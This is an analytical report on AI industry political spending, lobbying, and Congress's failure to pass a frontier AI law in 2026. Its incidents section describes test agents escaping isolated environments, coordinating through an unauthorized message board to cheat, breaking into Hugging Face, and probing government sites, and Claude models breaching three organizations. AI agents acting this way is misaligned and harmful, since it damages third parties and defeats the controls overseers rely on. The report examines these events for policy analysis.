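These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. By these figures, the side that wants more regulation spent more on these races, which contradicts the activist Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is closer to the truth for tech donors as a whole. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, though it is unclear how much of this concerned AI.

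Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence because many of its candidates had safe seats. Suppose, using invented odds, that 40 of the 48 each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had even odds. The expected number of winners would be 42, or about 88%, even if the group's money had no effect. In harder races its money often failed. American Mission and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 supporting two Republican House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

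Both networks focused mostly on primaries. They spent $50.7 million on them, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS. This fits the research on persuasion, but the Intercept's reporter also thinks the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centers had become.

A group can also support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so that they will listen to it later. Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte went on to co-write the FRONTIER Act, which would have regulated AI but also displaced state laws, as the group wanted. Public First supported Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democratic commission that rejected the June draft. It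 also supported the state legislators Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

Politicians do not always take the positions their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's most visible victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, one of the three state frontier laws. In November 2025 the group, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, announced that it would spend millions to defeat him. It ran ads about his past work for the data company Palantir and about donations from Palantir employees.

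Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned the spending would deter other legislators. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. On 23 June Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* gives Lasher 39.1% of the vote and Bores about 34%, with at least six other candidates sharing the rest.

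Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First says it spent $15 million for him. AI groups spent over $27 million on the race in total, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, so roughly $19 million was on his side. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave at least $10 million to help Lasher, which, added to Leading the Future's $8 million, made the outside money on the two sides about equal.

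To decide the race, the attack ads had to move about 2.5% of voters from Bores to Lasher, or about 5% from Bores to the other candidates. A shift of that size is possible in a primary, but there is no way to confirm that it happened. Lasher already had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and some observers think the attacks helped Bores by making him famous.

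The industry also did not clearly gain an ally. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat.

The campaign may have backfired as a threat. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman canceled a further $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. More than a hundred House Democrats asked for a vote on AI safeguards that September, so the defeat had not silenced them. The threat could have worked better on Republicans, whose votes a safety bill will need in the Senate, but there is no good test of that.

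Leading the Future had copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and the next year Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. These events are consistent with Fairshake's spending having scared other legislators into supporting the law, though Ohio's heavy vote for Trump may also have contributed to Brown's loss. In November 2026 Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning on unease about data centers.

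Candidates now also face spending by critics of AI. One such group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost his seat. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit.

### What research on lobbying predicts

The best-known test of whether the side with more money wins in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials, followed each issue for up to four years, and compared each side's resources with the outcome.

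The richer side did not win much more often. On most issues, each side was an alliance of wealthy and poorer groups, which partly canceled the advantage of money. The strongest pattern was that policy stayed the same, with no change on about six in ten issues after four years. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

Frontier AI fits this pattern well. The companies lobbied for preemption, which needed an act of Congress, and lost the Senate vote 99 to 1, but they faced no new duties as long as Congress did nothing. Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told the Financial Times that the industry had lost that fight resoundingly but still had a good quarter because very little had changed in regulation. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, which relays the interview, also quotes her view that weak executive measures are a result of the lobbying.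 That claim is harder to support than her point that the industry did well despite losing the vote.

Baumgartner's result does not show that money is harmless. Richer groups may have won the earlier struggles that shaped the existing rules. The sample also contained only issues that lobbyists were working on, so it could not include proposals that money had kept off the agenda. Still, most of the frontier bills were less than two years old in December 2026, so their failure so far would be unsurprising even if nobody had spent anything to stop them.

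There is less research on AI policy specifically. In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. They said companies exert influence by setting the agenda (15 of the 17 experts), advocacy (13), influencing academics (10) and controlling information (9).

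These answers suggest that much of companies' influence does not show up in their lobbying budgets. A company that decides which dangers officials discuss may never need to oppose a bill. But the study recorded the beliefs of 17 selected people before the super PACs existed, and it could not measure whether companies' influence changed any policy.

### Why the companies' requests have not produced a law

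The companies' positions on two California bills are more informative than their general statements. SB 1047, which Wiener wrote in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them and maintain a way to shut them down, and would have let the state sue developers over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed SB 53, the lighter disclosure law, a year later.

| Company | What it says it wants | What it did |
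|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A binding national law, with compulsory tests before release | Opposed SB 1047; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own |
| Anthropic | Federal audits and limits on pace, without broad preemption | Sought changes to SB 1047, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53 |
| Google | Signed an accord that says codifying its controls may make sense | Opposed SB 1047 |
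| Meta | Signed the same accord; opposes differing state rules | Opposed SB 1047; funds state candidates |
| Nvidia | Signed the same accord | Fought the Gain AI Act |
| Andreessen Horowitz | One national framework | Campaigned against SB 1047; funds Leading the Future |

One explanation is that the requests are sincere but other firms oppose them. If so, a company should support specific bills and accept some cost. Anthropic fits this fairly well. Its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence, because it already published most of what the law requires. The roughly $40 million it gave Public First Action is stronger evidence because it is a real cost, though the money could also be a good investment if it produces rules that hurt competitors more than Anthropic. Anthropic also wanted SB 1047 weakened before it would speak well of the bill.

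Alternatively, companies may want weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones. OpenAI's earlier record fits this explanation better. When it opposed SB 1047, it argued that the federal government should regulate frontier risks, and in March 2025 it proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. But the law it requested in June 2026 would require testing before release, which none of the three state frontier laws does. Such a law is hard to call a weak substitute, unless OpenAI expected Congress to remove the testing requirement and keep the preemption of state laws.

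Finally, a company may ask for a law it does not expect to pass so that it can look responsible and keep its freedom. If this is right, its support should weaken as a bill gets closer to passing. OpenAI's lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists safety oversight and testing among its subjects, along with antitrust protection for companies that share information. But filings omit positions, so they can't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists asked in private for what the company asked for in public.

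The most plausible explanation for Anthropic is the first, combined with some self-interest. For OpenAI, the evidence supports the second explanation until early 2026. After that, it does not yet distinguish between the first and the third. Brockman's donations are only partial evidence against OpenAI's sincerity, because he gave as an individual. The industry has no single position, which makes it easier for an undecided senator to find a company that agrees with him.

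Industry influence does not fully explain why no law passed. Even if every developer had sincerely wanted the FRONTIER Act in 2026, the dispute over state law, 41 senators or Trump could still have stopped it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

From January, supporting a law will be riskier for the companies because a Democratic House could pass one. Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would be a useful test of OpenAI in particular, since it would impose audits but leave stricter state laws in force. A company that mainly wants safety rules would probably lobby Republican senators to pass the bill, while one that mainly wants to escape state laws would probably ask them to block it.

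## Why the AI incidents of 2026 did not produce a federal law

Congress has sometimes regulated an industry over its objections after a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in September 2026, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). AI agents had broken into real companies that summer without being instructed to, but nobody had been physically hurt, and most of what the public knew came from the companies responsible.

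### The incidents

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could break into computer systems. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents stuck on such tasks escaped their isolated environments and searched for answers by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

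*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack.

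The known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The attack also did not help the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of them already had the answers they needed and were trying to get past a second check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

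OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access,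 so the models mostly assumed that the real targets were part of the exercise. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that several competitors made similar disclosures in the days and weeks after OpenAI's.

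On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed accounts or changed data at the commission. Transluce, a research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Former officials had warned in August that AI agents might intrude into government systems, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An attempted attack on the federal government might have alarmed Congress more than one on a private company, but the House had already left Washington.

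### From the attack to the recess

| Week beginning | News | Federal reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face has reported it to law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July |
| 27 July | AI employees publish their letter; Anthropic discloses three breaches | Officials finish the framework for the voluntary model review, by the White House's account |
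| 3 August | Companies and outside researchers are still investigating | The White House discusses the framework with companies |
| 10 and 17 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | No new frontier safety bill, apparently |
| 24 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | No new frontier safety bill, apparently |
| 31 August | Debate about the findings continues | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
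| 7 September | Coxon resigns; Amodei calls for a slower pace | Gottheimer and Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act; Hawley investigates OpenAI; Liccardo's letter circulates |
| 14 September | Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax | House Democrats meet privately about AI; Sanders schedules an expert briefing for senators; the House leaves |

The attack by 700 agents seems to have moved Congress very little. The FRONTIER Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, but it grew out of the June draft. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the attack when they announced their bill, and Hawley's investigation concerned it directly, but both came seven weeks after the admission and in the same week as Coxon's resignation. Coxon's resignation letter appears to have alarmed many lawmakers more than the attack did. Sanger and Volz write that until that week, many had seen AI mainly as a dispute over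 data centers.

Liccardo's letter asked Johnson to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session until Congress advanced bipartisan safeguards. *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of both parties had proposed such drastic action that week. But the final request came from 107 Democrats, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). House leaders had already canceled two weeks of work in late September so members could campaign, according to *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026).

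Johnson refused. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He also argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right and that the companies were responsible for safety. His argument about time was the strongest, since the parties had not agreed on a text. That same week he planned a vote on a bill to stop data centers from raising Americans' energy costs, a harm that voters could see on their electricity bills.

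### Kingdon's policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argues that a major policy change usually requires officials to recognize a problem, specialists to have a workable proposal and political conditions to favor action. The three develop largely independently. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and somebody has to connect the proposal to the problem before it closes. Kingdon based this account of how issues reach the top of the federal agenda on 247 interviews about health and transportation policy in the late 1970s.

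Officials only partly recognized the AI incidents as a problem for government. Kingdon distinguishes conditions, which people tolerate, from problems, which they think somebody should fix. Gottheimer called the Hugging Face attack "a real warning sign", but Johnson left the remedy to the companies.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. But they proposed different measures, including audits, a kill switch and a ban. Members who wanted to act quickly would have had to choose a bill and settle the preemption dispute in about a week.

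Political conditions were the least favorable to a federal law. Trump opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026), and Democrats expected to gain power by waiting. By 16 September, the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

Kingdon's theory fits the summer well, but it would fit almost any failed bill, since one can infer from the outcome whether the political will existed. The theory is more useful for looking ahead, because some policy windows open on a schedule. In January the Democratic takeover will end Johnson's control of the House floor, but Trump will still have his veto. By then the Hugging Face attack will be six months old, so attention to the problem may have faded just as the politics improve.

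### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event whose harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and which officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. An event can also count if it reveals the possibility of greater harm later, so a break-in that does little damage could still qualify.

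The Hugging Face attack was sudden and suggested greater dangers. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". But an incident that injures nobody creates little political pressure for a law.

The public also learned about the incidents in stages over more than two months. The victim spoke first, then the developer, then the outside investigators, and the news about government websites came last. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not known they were victims. It took time to understand what had happened because the evidence was in logs and transcripts, and Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events.

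Birkland also stresses that a group has to use the event to press for change. After an oil spill, environmental organizations can show pictures of dead seabirds, and fishermen can describe what they have lost. Hugging Face was an unusual victim because, in its disclosure, it advised other companies to keep a capable AI model of their own ready for defense but did not ask Congress for a law. The employees' letter came closer to the pressure Birkland describes, but its signers worked for the developers and asked for tools to slow AI down, not for compensation or punishment.

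There was no obvious villain either. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI was responsible for the test, but it had admitted its role and supported regulation, which made it harder to portray as an enemy.

The outside investigation left important questions about OpenAI's responsibility unanswered because the investigators' agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the full extent of the security compromise. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and these could take weeks or months. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes an official account that legislators can use, but no federal agency appears to have published one on the Hugging Face incident.

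A strong focusing event can break a deadlock over state law. For more than a decade, Congress failed to pass a comprehensive oil spill law, largely because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state liability rules. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Seventeen months later, a federal law took effect that let states keep stricter rules. Trahan and Obernolte are stuck on a similar question, but no AI incident has yet put comparable pressure on them.

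The Nvidia scandal came closer to producing a federal law. Within five weeks of the first story about Jensen Huang, the chip measures had cleared the last known objection from a key lawmaker. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says only that the affair "could have allowed" more powerful chips to reach Beijing. But the story was easy to understand and involved a famous executive and a suspected spy. Congress also had the bills ready and a yearly defense bill to attach them to.

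### Four earlier shocks

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The Washington Post published her story on 15 July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had been faltering, but after the article Congress strengthened and passed it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law is best known for requiring proof that drugs work, although thalidomide's main problem was that it was unsafe. Kefauver's allies had used a new problem to advance a proposal they already wanted, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

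The energy company Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001 after an accounting scandal, and many employees lost their jobs and retirement savings. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002. A stricter Senate bill had uncertain prospects until 25 June, when the telephone company WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days later. If AI follows this pattern, the Hugging Face attack may matter mainly because it prepared Congress for the next incident.

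The AP story with Warner's remark cites the response to the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that Washington can act quickly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. The House rejected a $700 billion rescue on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. But the rescue gave banks money and placed few lasting duties on them. The Dodd-Frank Act is a better comparison with an AI safety law because it regulated banks, and it was not enacted until July 2010.

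On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the world was warming. His testimony made headlines, but Congress never passed a general limit on greenhouse gas emissions. Its largest climate law, passed in 2022, relied mainly on subsidies. Climate change is the closest match to AI in one respect, because scientists were asking legislators to accept costs now to prevent greater harm later.

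| Starting point | Visible victims | Ready bill | Industry position | Days to next federal election | Days to a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide report, 15 July 1962 | Thousands of babies, mostly abroad | Yes | Drug makers resisted, then accepted parts | 114 | 87 |
| Enron bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Employees and investors | No | Accounting firms resisted | 338 | 240 |
| Lehman collapse, 15 September 2008 | Investors, borrowers and workers | No, but the Treasury had an earlier outline | Banks supported the rescue | 50 | 18 |
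| Hansen's testimony, 23 June 1988 | None clearly identifiable | No | Many fossil fuel companies later opposed limits | 138 | No general emissions limit |
| OpenAI's admission, 21 July 2026 | A few organizations, with little public damage | Drafts, but no agreed text | Divided; several developers asked for rules | 105 | None by 4 December, after 136 days |

Unlike the first three cases, the AI incidents had no victims whom the public could easily recognize. President Trump also opposed the main proposals on AI, whereas Kennedy and Bush both came to support the laws they signed, and Bush's Treasury had proposed the 2008 rescue.

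Neither the election calendar nor divided government fully explains why Congress did not act. Congress had only slightly more time in 1962 than in 2026, yet it finished the drug law 27 days before a midterm election. The Enron law and the financial rescue both passed under divided government. AI developers asked for rules, which should have made action easier than in 1962 or 2002. Rahm Emanuel, a former Obama chief of staff, told AP that Washington was "pushing an open door". But the requests also fed suspicion of regulatory capture, and the industry did not agree on one bill.

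Four selected cases cannot prove a rule, because several explanations fit all four and other cases contradict the simplest ones. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school, but a proposal to expand background checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate the following April. Visible victims are therefore not enough to make Congress act. They may not be necessary either, since in 1988 the Senate unanimously approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer, although most of the harm it was meant to prevent lay in the future. How quickly Congress appears to have acted also depends on the starting date. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took 35 days instead of 240 if the count starts at WorldCom's disclosure.

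### Whether a quick law would have been a good one

Johnson's defenders can point out that a shock often produces poor legislation. *A High Stakes AI Fight Gets Delayed*, an article on the partisan site Conservative Free Press, contrasts deliberation with "panic lawmaking" and argues that committees should have improved the bills before a vote in November. A week in September was very little time for members to decide which models to cover, who would enforce the rules and how to avoid crushing small developers.

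The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives this objection some support. In a 2005 article, the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that Congress had rushed to adopt several of the act's corporate governance rules, although the available research suggested that they would not work. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that one rule on internal controls would cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees, but a survey of large companies found an average first-year cost above $4 million, including those fees.

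Later evidence is more favorable to the act. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and found that compliance costs had fallen over time and financial reporting seemed to have improved. But they thought the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak, so it remains hard to say whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

The drug law suggests that preparing legislation before a crisis can reduce the danger of haste. Congress finished the law quickly, but Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959 and had introduced his bill in 1961, so members did not have to start drafting after the scandal and knew what they were voting on. Still, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without much improving their quality.

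The House did not use its delay in 2026 in the same way. It returned on 9 November, but by 4 December it had apparently still not held a hearing on the FRONTIER Act. A hearing could have examined the term "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The term might not cover even the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on such gaps without Trump's consent, before another incident forces a vote.
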